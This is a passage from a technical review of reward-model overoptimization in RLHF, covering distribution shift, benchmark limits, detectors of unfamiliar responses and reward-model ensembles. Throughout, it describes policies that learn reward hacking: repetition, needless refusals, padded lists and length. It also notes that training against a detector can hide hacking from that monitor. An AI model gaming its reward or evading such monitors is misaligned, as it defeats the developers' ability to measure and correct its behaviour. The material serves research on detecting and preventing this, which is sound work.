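ChatGPT wrote much of this data, and the models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current reward models. The gap between the two kinds of shift is a more lasting concern. It means that success on a very different task doesn't show that a reward model has learned what people want. Clymer and colleagues pointed out that a reward model used for training has to generalize well in the worst case, not only on average.

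### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a model computes its reward also affects the loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of the methods that need no separate reward model, but the policy it trains implies a reward for every response:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_ref is the policy before DPO, so a response gets a high reward if training made it more likely. Some developers use this implicit reward to label new pairs for another round of DPO, so its accuracy on unfamiliar responses matters.

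Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate output layer for the score. They used three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each of the three training sets described above, and five unfamiliar test sets for each training set. On familiar data, the two kinds did about equally well, averaging 76.6% for explicit and 76.7% for implicit models. On unfamiliar data, the averages fell to 66.3% for explicit and 63.5% for implicit models. The explicit model scored higher in about half the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data.

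These averages mix changes in prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each separately. To test new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write the responses and GPT-4 label them. To test new prompts, they switched from Reddit posts to news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

With Gemma-2B trained on Arena votes, the implicit reward was about 1 point better than the explicit one on two of the unfamiliar datasets. But the explicit reward was more useful for further training. Two more rounds of DPO raised the policy's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the training pairs, but only to 11.1% when training relied on the implicit reward.

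This difference is surprising because the two kinds of reward model can share the same base model, data and loss function. A 2025 follow-up, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, finds that implicit reward models rely more heavily on superficial token-level cues. A change of wording can therefore alter the reward even when the meaning stays much the same.

### What benchmark scores measure

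Current benchmarks cover more models and tasks than these experiments, but most don't isolate the effect of distribution shift. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most cases the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

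Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The prompts are new, but part of the drop comes from the format, which requires picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of pairs. To pick the best of four, it must get three comparisons right, and if its errors were independent, it would succeed 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Its score would fall by 17 points even if the inputs were just as familiar.

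In mid-2025 the top score was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. Among general language models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The order depended on the task. Gemini beat Skywork 89.8% to 77.6% in mathematics, but trailed it 80.5% to 98.4% at recognising responses that stayed on topic. Outsiders rarely know what preference data a commercial judge was trained on, so they can't tell which of these prompts were unfamiliar to it.

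Policy training requires a reward model to compare several responses from the same policy, while many benchmarks pair responses from different models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test closer to training. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from one language model, checked them against known answers or automatic tests, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The best scalar model averaged 69% accuracy, and the best judge, Claude 3.5, averaged 68%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 61%, with 70% on general knowledge but only 49% on programming. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 44% on programming, worse than guessing.

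These lower scores don't measure shift either, because two answers from one model may differ by only one faulty step, which makes them hard to tell apart even for a reward model trained on such pairs. Malik and colleagues list more specialised benchmarks for other languages, web agents, typing errors and answers based on retrieved documents. A low score on any of these would be equally ambiguous without a comparison, like the one Le and colleagues made, with a reward model trained on that kind of input.

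### Why a good average can miss a loss on the policy's responses

A benchmark average measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training produces new ones. RewardBench 2's responses came from 20 existing models and a few human writers, so they can't include what a policy will write after its next thousand updates. The average can also hide a large drop in one area. Because RewardBench 2 weights its six areas equally, a reward model could lose 30 points in the one area a developer cares about and only 5 points overall. Unlike a benchmark, policy training also favours responses that the reward model overrates.

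Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's results in use. They first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released SFT model. RewardBench 2 scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the chosen responses. They then trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 reward models, and the benchmark scores predicted these results much less well. The SFT model averaged 54.1 on their tasks before PPO. The table shows four of the reward models, with the best-of-16 and PPO results averaged over different sets of tasks.

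| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing among the SFT model's responses, yet it barely improved the policy in PPO. A reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark produced a much better policy. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so the model trained only on Skywork data was scoring responses to unfamiliar prompts, and its policy also performed worse. Benchmark scores did identify very poor reward models. One deliberately trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 and reduced the policy's average to 38.0.

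Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same family of models as the policy. Distribution shift would fit the pattern, because best-of-16 sampling leaves the policy unchanged while PPO changes it. But they didn't measure the reward models' accuracy on the trained policies' responses, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They also cite earlier work which found that, besides accuracy, the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's responses affects PPO training. Frick and colleagues had already found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

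Language-model judges show a similar mismatch. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on familiar data, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The paper suggests that distribution shift may be the cause, because the reasoning may support correct verdicts on the training data but become less reliable as the policy changes. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold reward model that scored the policies may have become less reliable on new responses.

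Rubrics don't prevent the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained with rubric rewards on medical questions was also tested on a different set, HealthBench-Hard. Its gold score there peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The most direct measurement is to compare the reward model's scores with the ground truth on the policy's own responses throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* did this using an answer key. Over a full training run, the calibrated judge scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for a standard judge. The calibrated judge did better at every level of difficulty, and its probabilities stayed about twice as close to the policy's true accuracy. These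 checks required no human labour because of the answer key, but for open-ended responses, people have to judge what the current policy writes.

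## Can one reward model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

People can't judge every new response, so developers want a detector that automatically flags inputs whose reward model scores deserve less trust. The detector computes one number per input without new human labels, and a high number means the input looks unlike some reference set. The simplest detectors use only the reward model's scores, while more elaborate ones use the network's internal state.

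### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues borrowed their detector from classification. A classifier gives each class a number called a logit, which training raises on inputs that resemble the examples of that class. If all the logits are low, the input resembles none of the classes. The energy score combines the logits into one number, and LeVine and colleagues replaced the logits with the rewards of the two responses in a pair:

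energy = −log( e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) )

A higher energy score is supposed to indicate a less familiar input. This score was chosen because it requires only the rewards. Other detectors need the network's internal state, its gradients or a change to its training. Measuring an input's distance from the training data is impossible when the developer keeps that data private.

They tested it with the same small reward model and translated Reddit summaries as in their accuracy experiments. The last column of the table gives FPR@95. By the usual convention, this is the share of unfamiliar pairs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar pairs.

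| Translated | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts (prompts) | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (responses) | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

These results are only slightly better than chance. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector would catch fewer than 30% of the pairs with translated summaries. It worked better than the reward model's own confidence, at least on scrambled text. Detection also became easier as the scrambling increased, so the detector was weakest on lightly altered responses, where the reward model was most overconfident.

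### Why high rewards look familiar

The energy formula can be rewritten as

energy = −max(r₀, r₁) − log( 1 + e^(−|r₀ − r₁|) )

The logarithm is always between 0 and 0.69, so the energy is roughly the higher of the two rewards with its sign reversed. Suppose the reward model gives the responses to one prompt scores of 1 and 0, and the responses to another prompt scores of 5 and 4. Its confidence is 73% in both cases, but the energies are −1.31 and −5.31. The detector treats the second pair as much more familiar, although the whole difference could come from the offset between prompts that training leaves free. (Adding one constant to the scores for every prompt would do no harm, because it would leave the order of the energies unchanged.)

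Classifiers have the same free offset, since adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the class probabilities. But a high logit is at least meant to indicate that an input resembles training examples, while a high reward is meant to indicate quality. Two bad responses that score −3 and −4 have an energy of 2.69 and look unfamiliar, even if the training data contained thousands like them.

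The energy score probably detected the translations because the reward model gave lower scores to summaries in the wrong language or with random words in them, so unfamiliar text also got low rewards. This stops being true when a policy trains against the reward model, because training raises rewards and therefore lowers energy. If the reward model overrates apologies, a policy that learns to apologise will look more familiar to the detector even as its responses move away from the training data. The AUROC for separating its responses from the SFT model's could then fall below 50%. Reversing the sign wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would then flag every high-scoring response, including the good ones.

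LeVine and colleagues tested translated and scrambled text, not the output of a trained policy, so their AUROCs aren't evidence about overoptimization. The energy score seems unsuitable for detecting overoptimization.

### Distance in the model's internal representation

A reward model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it outputs a score. Two responses can have the same score but very different representations, so the representation may reveal a change that the score does not. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The detector requires access to the reward model's internals and a different way of training the model, which they call InfoRM.

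InfoRM puts an information bottleneck between the language model and the reward. An encoder converts each prompt and response into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 dimensions. The model draws a random value from each of these normal distributions, and a small network called the decoder turns the values into a reward. Training maximises

log σ( r_preferred − r_rejected ) − β · ( KL_preferred + KL_rejected )

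The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's distributions for that response are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one dimension with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

KL = ½ ( m² + s² − 1 − log s² )

A dimension with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response adds no penalty, but it also carries no information about the response. A dimension with m = 2 and s = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats. Because carrying information increases the penalty, the encoder tends to keep only what helps it predict which response people preferred.

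Miao and colleagues describe this as filtering out features that are irrelevant to human preference, but the objective can only filter out features that don't help predict the training labels. If labellers usually preferred longer responses, length helps predict the labels, so the objective favours keeping it. Even so, policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model. InfoRM was also slightly more accurate on unfamiliar data, beating the standard reward model in all 16 combinations of four base models and four outside benchmarks, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The two were about equal on familiar data.

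To build the detector, the team ran the SFT model's responses through the encoder and computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. For a new response with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², measures how far a response's representation is from the average SFT representation, relative to how much SFT representations vary in that direction. If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. That gives each response a p-value, the probability that an SFT response would be at least as far from the mean. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value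 below a threshold α, such as 0.01.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the representation has only two dimensions, which are uncorrelated, and the SFT responses have a mean of 0 in both. Their variance is 3 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. For a new response at (3, 3),

D² = 3²/3 + 3²/1 = 12

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), which here is about 0.0025. Only about one SFT response in 400 would be at least this far out, so the detector flags the input.

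A response at (4.24, 0) is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it lies entirely in the direction in which SFT responses vary more. Its D² is therefore 6 and its p-value is 0.05, so the detector doesn't flag it. Miao and colleagues compared distance measures on one model and dataset. Normal and bad responses overlapped heavily in ordinary distance, and nearly all responses had a cosine distance close to zero. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups clearly.

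How unusual a squared distance (D²) is depends on the number of dimensions. At α = 0.01, the detector flags any D² above 9.2 in two dimensions and above about 168 in 128 dimensions, where the average SFT response has a D² of 128.

The detector also flags about 1% of responses from the unchanged SFT model, or about 10 in 1,000, because it counts any response with a p-value below 0.01 as an outlier. A MOP of 1% is therefore normal, and only a rise above it suggests that the policy's responses have shifted.

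### Tests on four models and fifteen datasets

Miao and colleagues trained policies from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and examined their responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. They tested whether outliers were cases of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or was far off topic.

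Hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses on all four models and all fifteen datasets. The trained policies' normal responses stayed close to the SFT model's responses. The second finding matters because a detector that flagged every change in the policy would also flag its improvements.

They then tracked MOP during training, on three datasets for all four models and on all fifteen for Llama2-7B. It stayed low at first and later rose sharply as outliers appeared. Late in training, policies trained against a standard reward model also got markedly worse in GPT-4's comparisons with the SFT model. Using MOP to decide when to stop such a run gave a better Llama2-7B policy than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty. A simpler stopping rule might have helped too, but the result suggests that MOP rises early enough to act on.

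This was an unusual use of a reward model, because InfoRM was used only to monitor the policy, which was trained against a standard reward model. An advantage of this setup is that training does not directly reward the policy for evading detection.

Miao and colleagues conclude that MOP applies only to InfoRM's representation. In a standard reward model's representation, they found that responses were more scattered and outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. A developer with an existing reward model would have to train a new one with a bottleneck, at least as a monitor, but the original preference pairs would be enough to train it.

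The labels are another weakness, because GPT-4 looked for repetition, needless refusals and irrelevance, which are easy to spot. A fluent, relevant answer with a false claim would probably have counted as normal. The experiments show that the distance detects obvious failures, but they don't show whether it detects subtle ones that a reward model might also overrate.

The p-values also depend on how the data was prepared. Miao and colleagues discarded SFT responses far from the centre so that the rest would be closer to a normal distribution, but this makes the estimated variance too small and every distance too large. In the two-dimensional example, dropping the outermost 10% of SFT responses before estimating the covariance makes the detector flag about 3.2% of SFT responses at α = 0.01, instead of 1%. The team also applied a mapping to the representations that made hacked responses stand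 out more. Neither step invalidates a comparison between two points in the same training run, but the chi-squared p-values shouldn't be treated as exact. It would be safer to measure the false alarm rate on SFT responses not used to fit the detector.

Finally, the reference set consists of SFT responses, not the reward model's training data. In these experiments, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, while the preference pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, as the KL divergence does, but in terms of features that matter to the reward model. If the reward model was already unreliable on the SFT model's responses, the detector would still treat those responses as normal.

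### The distance as a training penalty

Since hacked responses tend to be far from the SFT responses, Miao and colleagues also tried penalising the distance during training. The policy receives

r(x, y) − γ · D(x, y)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance (not squared) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A value of 0.1 worked best. In 128 dimensions, a typical SFT response then loses about 1.13 points and a response at the 1% outlier threshold loses about 1.30. The difference is only 0.17, so the penalty is gentle until a response is well outside the usual range.

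There is a theoretical argument for this form. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the representation, h, and the preference pairs determine the weights only approximately. The weights are well determined for features that varied a lot in the training responses and poorly determined for features that hardly varied. If w is the estimated set of weights and B limits the size of the estimation error, the lowest reward consistent with the data is

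wᵀh − √B · √( hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h )

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero. Subtracting it amounts to assuming the worst about each response, an approach called pessimism in reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues get their penalty by measuring the distance from the SFT mean instead.

The argument assumes that the preference pairs came from the SFT model and that the reward is linear in the features. The first assumption fails in the experiments, for the reason given above, and the second fails because InfoRM's decoder is a small nonlinear network. So the argument explains why such a penalty might work, but doesn't guarantee that it matches the reward model's uncertainty.

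The table compares policies trained against InfoRM with this latent penalty to policies trained against InfoRM with a KL penalty or no penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and each cell gives the percentages that the latent penalty won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Base model | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL |
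|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 32.0 – 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 31.6 – 27.5 |

On helpfulness prompts, where policies trained against InfoRM showed little hacking, the latent penalty was only slightly better than no penalty, and the KL penalty was much worse than either. On harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained, both penalties helped, the latent penalty slightly more. This fits the explanation that a KL penalty restricts the wording of every response, while the latent penalty restricts only changes that alter the encoder's output. The gap probably isn't due to poor tuning of the KL penalty, since the team chose its strength from eight values.

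MOP was also low for the policies trained with the latent penalty, but this is weak evidence that they weren't hacking. The penalty trains the policy to reduce the distance that MOP is based on, so MOP would fall even if the policy had found bad responses whose InfoRM representations look normal. A developer who trains against a detector needs another measure of quality. The GPT-4 comparisons provide one here, although GPT-4 also supplied the hacking labels.

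### Caution in best-of-N sampling

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cloud of points. Suppose SFT responses form two clusters, say refusals around −5 and answers around +5 in some dimension. A response at 0 is then at the centre of the fitted cloud and has a distance of zero, although no SFT response is near it.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured unfamiliarity without assuming any particular shape. They adapted a method for making reinforcement learning agents explore. In that method, a network learns to predict some property of the situations the agent has already met, and the agent earns a bonus where the prediction is poor, which suggests the situation is new. Yu and colleagues turned the bonus into a penalty, so that best-of-N sampling avoids responses that look new.

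They started with a frozen reward model and took the internal state of its tenth layer as the target. They then trained a second network, the predictor, to reproduce that state from the prompt and response, using up to 5,000 typical responses from the policy. With T for the reward model's internal state and P for the prediction, the cautious score of a response is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²

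Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and a prediction error of 2.5, and another has a reward of 1.2 and an error of 0.3. With λ = 0.8, their cautious scores are 0 and 0.96, so the second ranks higher despite its lower reward. The predictor needs prompts and sampled responses but no human labels, and the reward model doesn't change.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each question in three test sets. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The reward model was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, and an answer key determined which of the selected answers were correct. The predictor was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions, so the other two test sets were unfamiliar to it as well. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

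| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Selecting by reward alone showed the familiar rise and fall. Adding caution removed most of the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak by about 3 points. On the other two test sets, picking the response with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward model worked best.

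In Yu and colleagues' test on BIG-Bench Hard, selecting answers by reward reached a peak accuracy of 17.3%. The values of N tested included N = 1, where no selection takes place, so a single random answer from the policy was right at most about 17% of the time. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of 512 reduced accuracy to 1.7%, while choosing the most typical answer raised it to 22.1%. Caution therefore worked here as a separate selection method rather than as a way to tell which reward scores to trust, and using the reward model only made selection worse.

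### What the prediction error responds to

The choice of target mattered. The original exploration method uses a network with random weights as the target. When Yu and colleagues did the same, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's internal state. A response can apparently be unusual in many irrelevant ways, and the reward model's features are a better guide to the relevant ones.

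Predictors with lower training error weren't better at detecting unfamiliar responses. Those with the same architecture as the reward model had a training error of 0.127 and gave final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%. Simpler predictors had about twice the error but gave higher final accuracies, between 81.3% and 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger predictors also reproduced the reward model's state on unfamiliar responses, so their error no longer signaled unfamiliarity. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by its training error and needs to test it on examples known to be unfamiliar.

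Part of the signal on GSM8K came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy, incorrect solution without that ending first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. On another question, caution moved a short, correct solution with the right ending from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that on easy problems, where most responses contain the right answer, caution at least filters out the badly formatted ones.

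A response with no answer line is atypical, and catching it is useful. But a few lines of code could catch it too, so some of the improvement on GSM8K doesn't require a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The experiment would be more informative if every candidate had already passed a format check. It also used only reasoning tasks with answer keys. A preference for typical responses could do more harm on open-ended requests, where the best response may be unusual.

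Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. Suppose each response has two independent, normally distributed features, a and b, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is a, but the reward model gives a + 2b because b never varied in its training data. The highest-scoring of 512 responses has a true reward of about 1.36 on average, while the best available is about 3.04. Subtracting 2|b| as a penalty for unfamiliarity gives every response with a positive b exactly its true reward, and every response with a negative b less than its true reward. The selected response is therefore at least as good as the best response with a positive b. About half of the 512 responses have a positive b, so the selected response has a true reward of at least about 2.8 on average.

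In this setting the reward model errs only in the unfamiliar direction, so penalising unfamiliarity removes nearly all the harm. Real reward models also make mistakes on responses that look ordinary. A solution in the usual style and format with one wrong step in the middle would probably have a small prediction error and a small Mahalanobis distance, so neither detector would give a developer reason to doubt its score. The theory also doesn't reproduce the fall that Yu and colleagues observed, because the average true reward in this setting keeps rising with N even without caution.

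## Does disagreement between reward models reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A single reward model can give an ordinary score to a response with one wrong step, but several reward models may give it different scores. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately for the same task, often on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. The seed sets details such as the order of the training examples, so each member has slightly different parameters. The members should give similar scores to a response if the preference pairs determine how good it is. Otherwise, each member extrapolates differently, and the scores should spread out.

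The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation. If J members give a response the scores r₁ to r_J, with mean r̄, it is

s = √( Σ (r_j − r̄)² / (J − 1) )

Computing s requires only the scores, with no new human labels and no access to the networks' internal states.

### Turning several scores into one

Policy training needs a single number for each response. The mean rule uses r̄ and the median rule uses the middle score. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted rules start from the mean and subtract a penalty that grows with the spread, such as s itself. Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt:

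| | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Response B | 4.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.39 |

The mean rule picks B because one member gave it a very high score of 4.0, while the other three rules pick A. If that score is an error that only this member makes, the other three rules avoid it.

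The Bradley–Terry model leaves each member's offset free, which complicates these methods because members can give different scores while agreeing about a pair. If one member scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0, they agree completely about the pair, yet s is 2.83 for each response. The worst-case rule would also ignore the first member, because its scores are always higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls both members in the example towards 0.5 and −0.5. A developer with existing reward models could instead compare the members' score differences between two responses to the same prompt, since the offsets cancel.

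### Tests with a gold reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used Gao and colleagues' set-up with a gold reward model. They also ran versions with 25% label noise to imitate inconsistent real labellers. Their best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, which improved performance by up to 70%. The mean rule did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty, which didn't reduce performance. The findings held across reward model sizes and amounts of training data.

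Running several reward models multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a version that needs less compute, using one network with three output layers that each give their own score. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design also reduced overoptimization in PPO. The team used three members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five.

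Experiments of this kind may make ensembles look more effective than they are. If the gold model and all the ensemble members overrate the same feature, a policy that exploits the feature will appear to have improved.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human-annotated data and varied the source of the differences between ensemble members. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay consistent with a source document.

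On familiar data, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. They differed much more on the responses that optimisation selects. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries 1.96 higher, and models with other pretraining seeds scored them 1.68 higher. Two models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 26% if they didn't.

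As reinforcement learning continued, the ensemble members' rankings of the policy's responses became less correlated, especially with a weak KL penalty and different pretraining seeds. So disagreement tends to rise as a policy leaves the training distribution. But members built on the same pretrained model disagree less, because they share any errors inherited from it.

The table shows how often the chosen response beat a response from the SFT model. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons, and the candidates came from 3-billion-parameter reward models.

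| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus s | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen that data. Single models were still significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did significantly better than those with different fine-tuning seeds on summarization, but not on the assistant task.

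Averaging the reward models' scores did slightly better here than the rules that penalise disagreement. Most of the ensemble's benefit apparently came from averaging out its members' separate errors rather than from treating disagreement as a warning. The rules that penalise disagreement had a small advantage only with smaller reward models on the summaries. In the noisy-label result of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, only the mean failed.

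Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The next table shows the average score the larger model gave to assistant policies trained against the smallest reward models.

| Reward | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
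| Pretraining seeds, mean minus s | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

At the weakest penalty, the pretraining ensemble kept much of its quality, while the single model lost all of it. Penalising disagreement again did worse than taking the plain mean. With larger reward models, the pretraining ensembles had no such drop in quality at any penalty tested. But more overoptimization was apparent when PaLM 2 was the judge than when T5 was, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preference data can miss part of the problem.

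Pretraining five language models is expensive, and few developers would do it only to get a better reward model. WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) is cheaper. It averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has used only fine-tuning seeds. The merged network gives one score per response, so a developer who wants to monitor disagreement must also keep the separate models.

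### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five writing habits that policies developed during training even with a pretraining ensemble. In the assistant task's preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but after training, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On the task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

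Only three of the five ensemble members led the policy to write lists about half the time when used alone. Using the ensemble's mean also led it to write lists that often, so an error can remain after averaging even when two members mostly lack it.

In the earlier toy case, an ensemble can disagree more on unfamiliar input and still badly overrate it. The true reward is 2x − x², and each reward model is a straight line. Suppose five models are each fitted to their own 100 ratings of responses between x = 0 and x = 0.5, with a random error of 0.1 in each rating. The standard deviation of their scores is typically about 0.01 at the centre of that range and 0.12 at x = 2, an increase that a detector could easily pick up. But all five lines overrate the response at x = 2 by about 3, roughly 25 times the standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score only from about 3.04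 to 2.92, so optimising a policy against this score would still favour it over the best response, at x = 1, which scores about 1.5.

If all five lines were instead fitted to the same ratings, they would be identical and s would be zero everywhere. Neural networks trained on the same data with different seeds do differ, but their differences may be smaller than their error.

### The size of a shared error

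Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas that separate the part of the error an ensemble can detect from the part it can't. Write each member's error as e_j = c + u_j, where c is common to all members and u_j belongs to one member only. Averaging J members leaves c untouched and reduces the variance of the private errors by a factor of J. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then

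variance of the mean's error = σ² ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

expected s² = σ² (1 − ρ)

The common part doesn't appear in the second formula because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the spread. For five members whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the mean is √0.84, or about 0.92, while the typical disagreement is √0.2, or about 0.45. (Afrin and Shihab divide by J instead of J − 1 when computing disagreement, which gives 0.40.) A single member's typical error is 1, so averaging all five reduces it by only 8%.

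| Correlation between errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the mean | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

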